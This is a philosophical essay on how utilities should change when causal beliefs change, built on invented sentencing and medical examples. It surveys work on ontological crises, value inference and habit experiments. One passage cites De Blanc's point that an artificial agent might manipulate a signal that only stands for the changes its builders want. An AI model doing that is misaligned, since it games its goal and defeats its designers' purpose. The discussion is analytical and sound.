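The local terms also give an analyst an order in which to ask about values. The analyst starts with variables that have no effects and works backwards, asking each time what a variable adds once its direct effects are given. For the antibiotic, there are four steps:

1. How good is high welfare, compared with low?
2. Given the patient's welfare, how bad is a long stay?
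3. Given stay and welfare, how good is relief, and how bad is a reaction?
4. Given relief and reaction, what does the antibiotic itself add?

The answers come from separate questions, so the analyst still has to put them on a common scale, for example by asking the person to choose between gambles that involve outcomes from different steps. But the procedure can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million joint states, but if none has more than two direct effects, the procedure needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 answers.

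A program can use these terms to draw an influence diagram. For each variable whose local term is not zero, it adds a value node with arrows from that variable and its direct effects. In the prison graph, the retributivist's value node for punishment gets arrows from P, D and S. The arrows from D and S are unnecessary if his term is 5P, but the sterner retributivist's term is 5PS, so his node needs the arrow from S.

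### Which terms to revise

Since each term involves only a variable and its direct effects, a change to the graph affects only some of the terms. Vassend gives rules for two kinds of change:

- When someone intervenes on X, the direct causes of X lose an effect. Their terms need revising, and the others can stay.
- When the agent discovers an omitted shared effect, the new variable needs a term of its own, and its direct causes need revised terms.

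An appendix to Vassend's paper works through an intervention with illustrative numbers. High welfare is worth 100, a long stay −10, relief +10 and a reaction −30. The antibiotic itself adds +5 if there is relief and no reaction. Take a patient who receives it, gets relief, has a reaction, leaves hospital quickly and ends up well. Vassend's total is 100 + 0 + 10 − 30 − 5 = 75. (He elsewhere gives the antibiotic's term in this case as −15, which would make the total 65.)

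Now the doctor also gives a preventive drug that rules out reactions. This intervenes on the reaction, so the antibiotic no longer affects it, and the antibiotic's term depends only on relief. Vassend supposes that this term is +2 with relief and −8 without. The terms for welfare, stay and relief are unchanged, so the total for a patient who gets relief, leaves quickly and ends up well is 100 + 0 + 10 + 2 = 112.

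Vassend doesn't pursue the question of whether the doctor's ends change in this example. Before the intervention, a patient with the same relief, stay and welfare, and no reaction, would have scored 100 + 10 + 5 = 115. The new total is 3 points lower, although every variable in the graph has the same value. If the preventive drug has a drawback worth 3 points, the modeller should add it to the graph as a variable. If it has no drawback, the doctor now values the same complete state less, which is a change of ends, since a doctor with fixed ends would have kept the +5. The condition doesn't distinguish between these two cases, because it identifies the term to revise but not its new value.

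### Changed ends or reallocated value?

Discovering an omitted effect need not change anyone's ends. Suppose a modeller first graphs only the pill and the headache, and values the pill at +2 with a headache and −1 without. When the modeller adds relief to the graph, relief gets a term of 6 in the utility function and the pill's term becomes −1 in both cases. With a headache, the pill is still worth +2 overall, since 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2. The woman wants what she wanted before, but the utility function now attributes the pill's benefit to relief.

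Value has only been reallocated if every situation that both graphs can describe has the same total expected utility before and after the revision, using the same beliefs about what happens in that situation. The totals agree for the pill but not for Vassend's preventive drug.

Vassend points out that his condition constrains conditional values, not expected utilities, so a factor that makes relief more likely can still make the antibiotic a better choice. But the simplified formula he uses to show this averages only the antibiotic's own term over its effects. The same formula would give the pill −1 even for someone with a headache, because it leaves out the 6 for relief. To compare taking the pill with not taking it, one has to average the whole sum.

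The condition adds little to the calculation if an agent can already score complete states. The deterrence supporter put new probabilities into his graph, averaged U again, and got the right answer for every policy. The condition alone isn't enough to get the right answer. It requires a useless pill to be worth the same with and without a headache, but a constant +2 would satisfy it as well as the constant −1 that comes from the woman's ends.

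The condition is more useful when nobody has a full utility function, which is the usual situation. Doctors and patients have opinions about particular cases, and the condition can show that some of these opinions don't fit the causal graph they accept. It can also show an analyst which old answers may be out of date after a discovery. If harsh sentences turned out to have no effect on deterrence, the analyst would need to ask the retributivist about P again, since P has lost a direct effect. He might still answer wP, since a term flagged for review doesn't have to change.

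Vassend's wider project fits this reading. According to RaDe's *Towards a Theory of Rational Desire*, beliefs must meet strict standards under the usual theory, but desires need to be little more than coherent. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes the project's aim as a framework in which desires are rational insofar as they align with a person's circumstances and values. If values stay fixed, a revised local term can be a desire that has changed to fit new circumstances.

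### History, motives and desert

Vassend denies that his condition, which rests on causal decision theory, suits only consequentialists, who judge things by their results. A strict consequentialist would say that a state's history shouldn't affect its value once the state has come about, but Vassend's condition makes only non-causes irrelevant, so a state's causes can still matter. The man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage can satisfy the condition, because the marriage is among the causes of his having the ring.

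Vassend also considers the view that an act's value depends on the motive behind it. If the graph contains the motive, the motive is a cause of the act and may affect its value. Consequences are irrelevant on this view anyway. He therefore thinks the condition is compatible with non-consequentialist ethics, but he leaves the full defence for elsewhere.

The reply works for motives, but desert is a harder case. The retributivist values punishment only when it falls on the guilty, which the term 5PG represents. In a court that works, guilt is one of the causes of punishment, so the condition allows the value of punishment to depend on guilt. (The formula assigns the 5 to guilt, because punishment is a direct effect of guilt, but the total is right.) Suppose he then discovers that the court hands out harsh sentences by lot, so guilt is no longer a cause of punishment. The condition now requires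 that, once deterrence and suffering are given, a harsh sentence has the same value whether the prisoner is guilty or innocent. But he still values a harsh sentence 5 more than an ordinary one if the prisoner is guilty, and no more if the prisoner is innocent. He could satisfy the condition only by no longer caring who gets punished.

He can't avoid this by adding a variable for "justice done", since guilt and punishment wouldn't cause it. He has to reject the CDT property, because he thinks the value of a sentence depends on the prisoner's guilt, which the sentence doesn't affect, even when all the sentence's effects are known. This doesn't make him irrational, since his ends are a clear function over complete states, and we can calculate expected utility from them as before. So the condition is better understood as a rule for agents who accept its premises than as a requirement on all rational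 values.

Medical ethics has a similar case. *The Application Matters* (2026) discusses utilities that depend on what would otherwise have happened, as in "first, do no harm". A doctor who holds this principle may think that giving a drug to a patient who then dies is worse if the patient would have lived without it. We can add a variable for whether the patient would survive untreated. This variable affects survival, but it doesn't affect the decision to give the drug if the doctor can't observe it. The condition would then make the variable irrelevant once we know that the patient died, but this doctor needs it to distinguish a harmful treatment from a futile one.

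### One known graph, without loops

Vassend's condition connects a utility function to a single graph that the agent accepts, and he names uncertainty about the graph as something for later work. Suppose the woman gives credence q to the graph in which the pill works half the time and the rest to the graph in which it does nothing. With a headache, the pill is worth

q × 2 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 3q − 1

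and without one it is worth −1. At q = 0.1 these come to −0.7 and −1. The graph she considers far more likely has no arrow from the pill to relief, but she would be wrong to follow it and treat her headache as irrelevant. That would be correct only at q = 0, when she is certain.

She can avoid this by drawing one graph that includes the arrows from both, in which the pill has a 5% chance of working. But this doesn't help if the candidate graphs differ in the direction of an arrow. The supporter may be unsure whether harsh sentences reduce crime or low crime leads courts to sentence harshly, and a graph with both arrows has a loop. He would have to keep the two graphs separate, revise the utilities for each, and average the results.

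Real feedback also produces loops. Crime may affect sentencing, which in turn affects crime. A modeller can usually remove such a loop by giving each year its own variables, so that this year's crime affects next year's sentences. This adds many variables, and the modeller has to decide whether to give a victim next year the same weight as a victim now.

### When the valued variable disappears

In all these cases, the new graph still contained the things the agent valued, but a new graph can also leave them out. For example, a person may stop believing in souls, or come to think that family honour was never more than gossip. If her utility function contains a variable that her new graph lacks, it isn't obvious how she should calculate utility.

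A third supporter of harsh sentences is a religious woman who has the deterrence supporter's ends and one more, the salvation of an offender's soul. She gives salvation a weight of 6 and believes that harsh sentences raise its chance by 0.5, so harsh sentences are worth 1 + 0.5 × 6 = +4 to her. (These numbers are also invented.) She later stops believing that souls exist.

The simplest treatment is to keep the variable and set it to 0. No soul is ever saved, so the term stays in her utility function but makes no difference, and harsh sentences are worth +1. Alternatively, she may decide that remorse was what she had cared about all along, and give it the weight of 6. If she believes that harsh sentences lower the chance of remorse by 0.25, they are worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and she should oppose them. Whether she should support harsh sentences after losing her belief therefore depends on how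 she translates her old end.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an *ontological crisis*. It arises when an agent replaces its *ontology*, the set of states and things its model contains, and its old goal is no longer well defined in the new ontology. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If someone replaces its model with a quantum one that contains no reference to atoms, the agent can't apply the definition. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same, would avoid the problem. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build agents want changes in the world, and an agent might manipulate a signal that only stands for those changes.

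His solution is a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The map can be uncertain, so that it assigns a new state to several old states with different probabilities. The agent then gives each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

U_new(new state) = Σ U_old(old state) × φ(old state | new state)

De Blanc looks for the translation φ that makes the two models behave most alike. He considers simple models in which the agent's actions move it between hidden states, and each state produces sensor readings. If φ is good, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the prediction back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The same should work in the other direction, and the sensor readings should match too. A computer searches for the φ and return map that minimize these mismatches, ignoring the states'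 labels.

He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten searches matched the positions like this:

| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
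|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and everything else gets 0, as most people would expect. But this goal was easy to translate, because the agent can see when it is at the end. If it had wanted to stand in the second of the four positions, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle one. The middle may be half as good, but if the agent wanted to be one step from the left wall, the middle is worth nothing. We can't tell which is right from the map, because it doesn't include the agent's reason for wanting to be there.

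De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it applies only to certain models and takes too much computation for large ones. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He hoped to start a discussion of the problem, and several people have taken it up.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replies in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house, until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics. Its utility function only accepts objects with shapes and colours as input, so it produces an error when given particles, and the robot crashes. Dai thinks people avoid this by never making the full replacement. They still think in terms of themselves, other people and inert matter, and use physics only for particular calculations. This lets them care about pain without deciding which movements of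 particles constitute it. He doubts this would still work in a future with many copies of one mind, or minds that merge.

LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai considers this a mild case at most, because the believer can keep the old model and set the number of gods to zero. The simplest treatment of the woman who believed in souls makes the same kind of change. But a mild change to a model can have large effects on valuations. One commenter on Dai's post describes a person who puts God's displeasure ahead of everything else. In practice, even a tiny chance of displeasing God would have decided each of that person's choices, and lesser concerns would hardly have counted. If the number of gods is set to zero, those lesser concerns decide every choice.

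Another commenter distinguishes between discovering that something is not *fundamental*, as with temperature, and discovering that it is not *real*, as with souls if the woman is right. Temperature still exists, and a physicist can say which arrangements of matter have which temperature, so an agent that values a warm room can in principle work out which of the new states count as warm. If souls aren't real, the agent has no such definition to find. This seems the most useful distinction in the discussion, though it isn't always clear how to classify a case. Honour might be unreal, or it might be real and consist of other people's respect.

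In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky suggests a default for things that are real but not fundamental. Astronomers expect a new theory to explain why the Sun appears to rise, not to deny that it appears to, and he proposes an analogous principle for moral philosophy. By default, then, learning what pain is made of should not make anyone indifferent to it. This is a reasonable starting point, but it favours the old values from the outset, so it can't also be evidence that they survived the change.

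Rescued variables also cause a technical problem for causal graphs. In a graph that includes both temperature and the motion of particles, the motion determines the temperature by definition. *Factored space models* (2024) points out that when variables are related this way, generally no causal graph meets the Markov condition and also has arrows that imply every independence among the variables. It offers a different kind of model for variables at several levels of abstraction. A modeller who keeps using graphs can include the temperature or the particles, but should not treat one as a separate cause of the other.

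Even for real things, matching what an agent observes may not be enough. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people's values are a function of hidden variables in their models, not of what they see. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world has a genocide in an obscure place, but the pictures don't draw attention to it, so the person ranks the two about equally, even though they would prefer the world without the genocide. So a translation that preserved only their observations could lose what they care about most.

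Any translation therefore has to assume that something in the new model corresponds to the old variable, and that certain features of the old variable should be preserved. De Blanc preserves the results of actions and the sensor readings. If the religious woman had believed that saved souls show remorse in this life, his method might well lead her to value remorse. If she had believed that salvation makes no observable difference until after death, her old model predicts the same observations whether or not a soul is saved, so every translation fits them equally well. She could instead preserve her reason for valuing salvation, such as the offender's lasting good. That might lead her to care about his life after prison, which was not in her graph. Dai thinks there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrariness in morals. Even if he is wrong, she cannot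 determine from either the old model or the new one which feature of salvation mattered.

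## How can a changed belief be told from a changed goal?

Suppose a politician who has opposed harsh sentences for years begins to support them, and the value she places on them rises from −3 to +1. With the same invented numbers as before, two different changes could explain this. Her ends may be unchanged (w = 0), while her estimate of the chance of deterrence under harsh sentences has risen from 0.375 to 0.875. In that case, we can call her a deterrence supporter. Or she may be as sceptical about deterrence as ever, but now think that offenders deserve harsh sentences (w = 4). Harsh sentences then yield 10 × 0.4 − 4 + 4 = 4 and ordinary ones yield 3, so the difference is again +1. In that case, we can call her the sceptic.

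We can't tell from her votes on sentencing which change took place, because both explanations predict the same votes. We need a case where they predict different choices. Suppose the police start catching almost every offender, which guarantees deterrence whatever the courts do. Harsh sentences then protect nobody. For the deterrence supporter they only add suffering, so they are worth −4. For the sceptic they add both suffering (−4) and desert (+4), which sum to 0, so she doesn't mind which kind of sentence the courts impose.

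This choice works because the politician's beliefs about how well prisons deter don't affect her answer once deterrence is guaranteed. She would have answered −4 before her conversion, so if she still answers −4, she changed her mind about deterrence.

Many other questions would not separate the two. The power to guarantee deterrence is worth 5 to both, since each can get 4 without it and 9 with it. The kindly run prison, which deters as well as a harsh one but adds no suffering, is also worth 5 to both. An answer of 0 doesn't prove that her goals have changed. She might have w = 0 and little confidence in deterrence, but have come to believe that harsh sentences add no suffering.

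| Choice | Deterrence supporter | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rather than ordinary sentences | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The same, with deterrence guaranteed | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Kindly run prison rather than ordinary sentences | +5 | +5 | +1 |

Asking about guaranteed deterrence separates the supporter from the other two, and asking about a kindly run prison separates the sceptic from the optimist. To isolate the intrinsic value of punishment in one step, we would have to hold deterrence, victims and suffering fixed together, as in the test for a mere means. The politician would also have to accept the question's assumptions. If she doubts that the police can deter anyone without long sentences, her answer will partly reflect that doubt.

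### Choices that reveal a causal model

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, consider an agent that ranks all possible interventions on a set of variables, including conditional plans such as "if the district has effective police, impose ordinary sentences, and otherwise impose harsh ones". They prove that if the ranking meets five axioms, we can construct a causal model, a probability distribution over outside conditions and a utility function that reproduce it. Under these, the agent prefers one plan to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

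The construction uses indifference to identify causal beliefs. Suppose that, for a certain kind of district, a person is just as happy with harsh sentences alone as with harsh sentences plus a guarantee of deterrence. Apparently she thinks that harsh sentences would deter people there anyway, so the guarantee adds nothing. If she would rather have the guarantee, she thinks that harsh sentences alone wouldn't deter them.

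One axiom is a general consistency condition. The others require that every intervention has a definite result, that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, that outside conditions determine everything else, and that causes never form a loop. The axioms therefore allow a person to be unsure how well harsh sentences deter crime, because we can treat the answer as an outside condition. But the ban on loops doesn't allow her to be unsure which of two variables causes the other.

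A person may also be indifferent because he doesn't care about the effect. In a district where deterrence would make no difference to the number of victims, the deterrence supporter has no reason to want it, so we can't tell from his choices whether he thinks harsh sentences would deter people there. Halpern and Piermont show that only one causal model fits the agent's ranking if the agent is never indifferent in this way. Purely instrumental variables such as deterrence violate that condition, because nobody cares about them once their effects are fixed. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the agent's choices, since all the models that fit the ranking predict the same ones.

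A more serious ambiguity affects the other two parts. Halpern and Piermont prove uniqueness only for the causal model, and their framework allows utility to depend on outside conditions. Suppose one woman thinks that harsh sentences work in half of all districts, and cares equally about every district. Another thinks they work in only a third, but gives everything that happens in those districts twice the weight. In the expected utility formula, the districts where harsh sentences work and those where they don't count equally for both women, at 1/2 each for the first and 2/3 each (1/3 × 2 and 2/3 × 1) for the second. The women therefore rank every policy identically, although they differ in both beliefs and ends. The prison model avoids this only because its utility function, U = 10V − 4S + wP, has the same weights everywhere, which is an assumption about ends that a ranking of policies can't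 confirm.

Monetary bets can help tell a changed belief from a changed goal. In *Causality* (Schenone, 2018), an agent chooses an intervention together with a bet on the variables the intervention leaves alone. The agent believes that one variable causes another if the agent's bets on the second change when an intervention changes the first and holds all the remaining variables fixed. In Schenone's example, a statistician named Alex bets that Mr Kane earns over $100,000 a year if he has a college degree, but not if he has only a high school degree. She still thinks making everyone take a degree would be useless, because she attributes both degrees and earnings to ability. Her bets after observing a degree therefore differ from her bets after someone imposes one.

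Schenone proves that if the agent's choices meet his axioms, they determine a unique causal graph and its probabilities. His axioms require every combination of the variables' values to have positive probability, so they would exclude the equation S := P, under which harsh sentences always bring suffering. They also assume that a dollar is worth the same to the agent under every policy, so an observer can infer the agent's beliefs from its bets, but nothing about its ends beyond the value of money.

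We could offer the politician a bet that pays $1 if there are fewer victims under harsh sentences and costs her $1 if there aren't. A deterrence supporter puts the chance at 0.8 and accepts, while a sceptic puts it at 0.4 and refuses. If we already know the weights on victims and suffering, we can then calculate w from her valuation of +1. For the sceptic, 1 = 10 × (0.4 − 0.3) − 4 + w, so w = 4. This method would fail if she valued money differently depending on how many victims there were, for instance because she planned to donate her winnings to them.

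Nobody could ask a real person all these questions. An intervention can set each of the four variables in the prison graph to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, which makes 81 interventions and 3,240 pairs to compare, even without conditional plans. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review of the field, calls the number of choices both theorems require impractically large. It contrasts the theorems with a method by Ellis and Thysen that needs only choices of a single action but assumes that people make no mistakes when they fit causal models to data.

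Asking people what they believe may be more practical, though the form of the question matters. According to the same review, Ambuehl and Huang asked people about the effect of every possible intervention on three yes-or-no variables. The answers predicted their choices well, but the causal graphs the same people drew predicted neither their choices nor their other answers.

Mistakes in calculation can look like differences in goals. The review describes an experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann in which participants had to work out what would happen under each of two possible models. They used only the likelier model, though they still acknowledged that the other might be true. A deterrence supporter who gives the strong-deterrence model a credence of 0.6 should value harsh sentences at 4 × 0.6 − 3 = −0.6. If he ignores the weak model, he will value them at +1. An analyst who knew his credence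 and assumed he had averaged correctly would explain the gap by concluding that he values desert for its own sake, with w = 1.6.

### Inferring values from other values

Everyday behaviour rarely includes the choices that would distinguish a person's beliefs from their ends. Voters, for example, can't choose a sentencing policy with the level of deterrence held fixed. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. Watching him take more cans won't settle which is true if he keeps making the same mistake, but other information can, such as knowing that he hates anchovies.

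De Font-Reaulx thinks that an AI system inferring people's values from their behaviour would miss most of them, even if its inference were perfect, because people never get to act on most of their values. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. We can still be confident that a stranger shares this value, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone cares about, such as health.

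His proposal is to infer values from other values, with the help of the person's causal beliefs. If Miriam doesn't want the flu and believes that a vaccine helps prevent it, she will value being vaccinated. The inference can also run backwards, from seeing her get the vaccine to concluding that she wants to avoid the flu. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes:

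V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

In the original model, r for harsh sentences is w, the impact on deterrence is 5, and the impact on suffering is −4. The sum is w + 5 − 4 = 1 + w, as before.

De Font-Reaulx criticises inverse reinforcement learning, a common approach in which an AI system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Such a system might conclude that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding. That would predict her behaviour at the clinic but omit the reason for it, so the system couldn't infer that she also wants to avoid the flu in other ways. It would also keep arranging vaccinations for her after she learned that the vaccine didn't work.

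His approach reduces the number of values a learner has to observe, but the identification problem remains. A learner can't infer Miriam's aversion to flu from her vaccination without knowing what she thinks the vaccine does. She might expect no protection and get vaccinated because her employer insists. The scorpion is an easy case because almost any plausible set of human ends would make it unwelcome. Support for harsh sentences is harder to interpret, since the deterrence supporter and the sceptic both have plausible ends and agree on the policy.

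De Font-Reaulx ends by asking whether an AI system should help someone smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health, or serve the preference he would have if he knew the truth. He leaves the question open. The equivalent for prisons is a deterrence supporter who is wrong that harsh sentences deter crime. He values harsh sentences at +1, but by his own ends they are worth −3.

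If serving people means serving their ends, the answer seems to be −3. But a helper who acts on that has to be right about both the effects of harsh sentences and the man's ends. If he is a sceptic, he already knows that harsh sentences deter few people and values them at +1 anyway. A helper who took him for a deterrence supporter would overrule a fully informed preference, thinking it was a mistake. Telling him about the evidence first would usually be better. That leaves the decision with him, and his response helps to identify his ends, since accepting the evidence would change a deterrence supporter's mind but not a sceptic's.

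### Do valuations follow causal beliefs?

All these inferences assume that people's valuations change when their beliefs do. Psychologists have tested something close to this with two kinds of experiment, in which a person or animal first learns to perform an action for a reward. In *contingency degradation*, the action stops causing the reward. In *outcome devaluation*, the action would still produce the reward, but the agent no longer wants it. An agent that works out what its actions are worth should stop in both cases. If it carries on, psychologists usually attribute this to habit, in which the situation triggers the action without any thought of the outcome.

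*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive by letting the rats eat their fill or by giving them a drug that makes them ill after eating the pellets. When the rats return to the lever, they receive no pellets, so they can't learn anything new about what pressing does. Rats with moderate training press less than rats that still want the pellets, but rats with extensive training keep pressing for food they no longer want.

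For years, only one experiment had shown the same effect of training in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day cut back on pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for three.

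De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such habits and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and the extra practice made no significant difference to this gap. When 72 participants did a version with unpleasant noises, the corresponding response fell by 79%, and people who had practised 96 times with each signal adjusted no worse than those who had practised four times. A third experiment compared 32 repetitions with 160 in a game where some coins suddenly lost their value. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi and colleagues' procedure. Given the size of the original effect,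 16 participants should have been enough to replicate it, and de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each group.

De Wit and colleagues call all of these devaluation experiments, but some changed the participants' causal beliefs rather than their ends. After the experimenters disconnected the electrodes, the students disliked shocks as much as before but no longer believed that the signal led to one. The coins, too, had mattered only for the prizes they could win. Eating one's fill of a snack comes closer to changing what a person wants. Making a rat ill could change its beliefs about what pellets do, its taste for them, or both.

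Contingency degradation tests causal beliefs more directly. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025), students could press a key whenever a shape appeared, and the reward was coins. During training, pressing gave a 0.6 chance of coins and not pressing gave no chance. In the test, pressing still gave a 0.6 chance, but not pressing gave a 0.9 chance. If a payout is worth 1, the value of pressing relative to not pressing fell from +0.6 to −0.3. Each student had trained four times as long with one shape as with another.

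On average, the students noticed the change and adjusted. In the largest of the three experiments, with 147 students, they pressed 0.91 times a second for both shapes during training. In the test, the rate fell to 0.38 for the less practised shape and 0.40 for the more practised one. Practice also had no significant effect in the planned comparisons of the two smaller experiments, which had 50 and 57 students. An unplanned comparison in one of them suggested an effect, but it did not appear in the largest experiment. The evidence against an effect was only moderate in the smaller experiments and weak in one of the main comparisons in the largest, so a slight effect of practice remains possible.

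Some students kept pressing the key throughout, but they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing produced coins. Their persistence therefore suggests that their behaviour still followed their beliefs, even though those beliefs were wrong. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that persistence can also be misread in devaluation studies, where goal-directed actions can look like habits because the experimenters didn't make the outcome unattractive enough.

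Persistence can also be rational when an action has become less effective but still helps. Molinero and colleagues apply this to a study by Vaghi and colleagues, in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding more than other people did after an action's effect had weakened. Responding was still the best strategy because it carried no penalty and raised the chance of a reward. The retributivist who kept supporting harsh sentences after learning that they deter less was in a similar position.

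People form habits that compete with their goals, but these habits show up mainly under time pressure. Molinero and colleagues cite an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised one set of responses and then had to switch to another. Participants made habitual errors when they had 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to prepare, but not when they had longer.

Together, these experiments suggest that when people have time to think, their simple actions follow their causal beliefs fairly closely, but they don't show that those beliefs are accurate. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes a typical experiment in which 80 of 100 patients recover with a medicine and 16 of 20 recover without it. The recovery rate is 80% either way, but the average participant infers that the medicine works. Pressing keys for coins is also not much like forming a view about prisons,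 so surveys on punishment are better evidence about those views.

### Means that become ends

In the 1930s, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that motives can outlive the purposes they once served, a phenomenon he called *functional autonomy*. One of his examples is a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea, even though he may now be a wealthy banker. If Allport is right, something can start with only instrumental value and acquire intrinsic value later.

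Suppose a judge begins to impose harsh sentences because she thinks they deter crime. Twenty years later she accepts that they deter few people, but they still seem right to her. If this is functional autonomy, her w has risen from 0. A model with fixed ends could then describe her at any one time but not over the whole twenty years, because she would need a different utility function at the end from the one she had at the start.

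Her ends may not have changed at all, however. She may be relying on a value that she worked out long ago and never updated. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from reward, contains a precise version of this idea. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, explains it with an algorithm called Q-learning, which stores a value Q for each action in each situation. After each action, it adjusts the stored value:

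new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the weight on the future, and "best next Q" is the stored value of the best action available in the next situation. Reward corresponds roughly to intrinsic value, while Q also includes the value of what an action leads to. Ordering an ice cream has a high Q but little reward, because the pleasure comes later.

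Suppose the judge's stored value for harsh sentences is +1, though each one now brings a reward of −3 compared with an ordinary sentence. With α = 0.1 and no later effects, her stored value falls to 1 + 0.1 × (−3 − 1) = 0.6 after one case and drops below zero after the third. Reading research wouldn't change her stored value, because this algorithm updates it only from the rewards that follow her own actions. The deterrence supporter's valuation went from +1 to −3 at once because he recalculated it from his graph.

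The choice that separated the deterrence supporter from the sceptic can mislead us when the judge relies on a stored value. If we ask her about harsh sentences when the police already guarantee deterrence, she may consult that value and answer +1. Taken at face value, this means −4 + w = 1, so w = 5. Since she also values harsh sentences at +1 without the guarantee, we would conclude that she thinks they have no effect on the number of victims. We would have mistaken a deterrence supporter with an outdated valuation for a retributivist who doesn't believe in deterrence. The remedy is to give her time and ask her to work through what harsh sentences now achieve. Her valuation should then fall if it was outdated, but not if harsh sentences have become an autonomous end for her. Even this isn't conclusive, since someone who feels sure of a policy may come up with a theory of what criminals deserve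 to justify it.

A model with fixed ends can therefore still be a good description of someone who relies on stored values, as long as we take its results as what she would value after recalculating, which her present behaviour may not yet reflect.

*Habitual Control of Goal Selection in Humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposes that people may choose goals by habit, because those goals have been rewarding before, and then plan flexibly how to achieve them. This takes less computation than planning everything from scratch, and the paper reports evidence that people do it in a sequential decision task.

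If a ministry of justice that pursued deterrence in this way learned that prisons deter few people, it would look for something that deters more. But if it learned that deterrence spares only half as many victims as it had thought, it would go on treating deterrence as worth 8. It would still value harsh sentences at 0.625 × 8 − 4 = +1, although by its own ultimate ends they would be worth −1.5. Deterrence would not have become one of its ultimate ends, though, and the ministry should revise the +1 if someone persuades it to reconsider why it wanted deterrence.

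### Values in the choice of categories

Aronowitz thinks that even a complete list of a person's rewards and stored values would leave out some of what they value. To plan, people have to divide the endless ways a day could go into a manageable set of options and outcomes, which she calls a *state space*. In her view, this division partly constitutes what a person values.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she instead asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might well eat something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because she still divides the possibilities according to her old values.

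Aronowitz argues that people's categories don't merely reflect their values, past or present. She accepts that the categories of an artificial agent do, if its designer fixes its rewards and then chooses the categories that serve them best. In one study she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press when someone changed direction, where French tends to use a new verb. Such divisions come from language, culture and memory, and people don't redraw them each time their goals change. But verbs of motion have little to do with values, and Aronowitz says she knows of no study that has tested whether past values persist in people's categories. She infers that they do from the finding that memories are slow to update.

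Aronowitz's example of Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds, shows the practical difference. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes and chooses double, which are slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters far more, but he doesn't think to compare windows by coating. If values are only rewards, Hamza just needs better categories. Aronowitz thinks that if he keeps doing this, he is ambivalent about birds and could become consistent either by changing his categories or by caring less about birds.

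Hamza's case, at least as she describes it, seems only to require better categories. If the shop assistant asked him whether he wanted coated windows, he would say yes at once, which is good evidence that he cares about birds and just hadn't thought of coatings. But the example creates a problem for anyone who infers ends from choices. A choice shows a preference only among the options the person considered, so an observer who assumed that Hamza had considered coatings would conclude that he doesn't care much about birds.

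In a causal graph, categories correspond to the choice of variables. The modeller can leave "meat or dairy" in Masha's graph without an arrow to her utility, to show that she notices the distinction but gives it no weight. The judge might likewise stop believing in desert but still begin every case by asking what the offender deserves. She would then compare longer and shorter sentences without considering treatment for addiction, and her record would look as if w were positive. If a lawyer proposed treatment and she readily agreed, that would be evidence that w was 0.

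## When can a moral disagreement be traced to causal beliefs?

Two people who disagree about harsh sentences may differ in their causal beliefs, in their ends, or in both. Suppose four voters use the utility function U = 10V − 4S + wP, with the same invented numbers as before. Anna and Bruno give no weight to desert (w = 0), while Clara and Dan give it a weight of 5. Anna and Clara think that harsh sentences bring a 0.875 chance of deterrence, but Bruno and Dan put the chance at only 0.375. Compared with ordinary sentences, harsh ones are worth this much to them:

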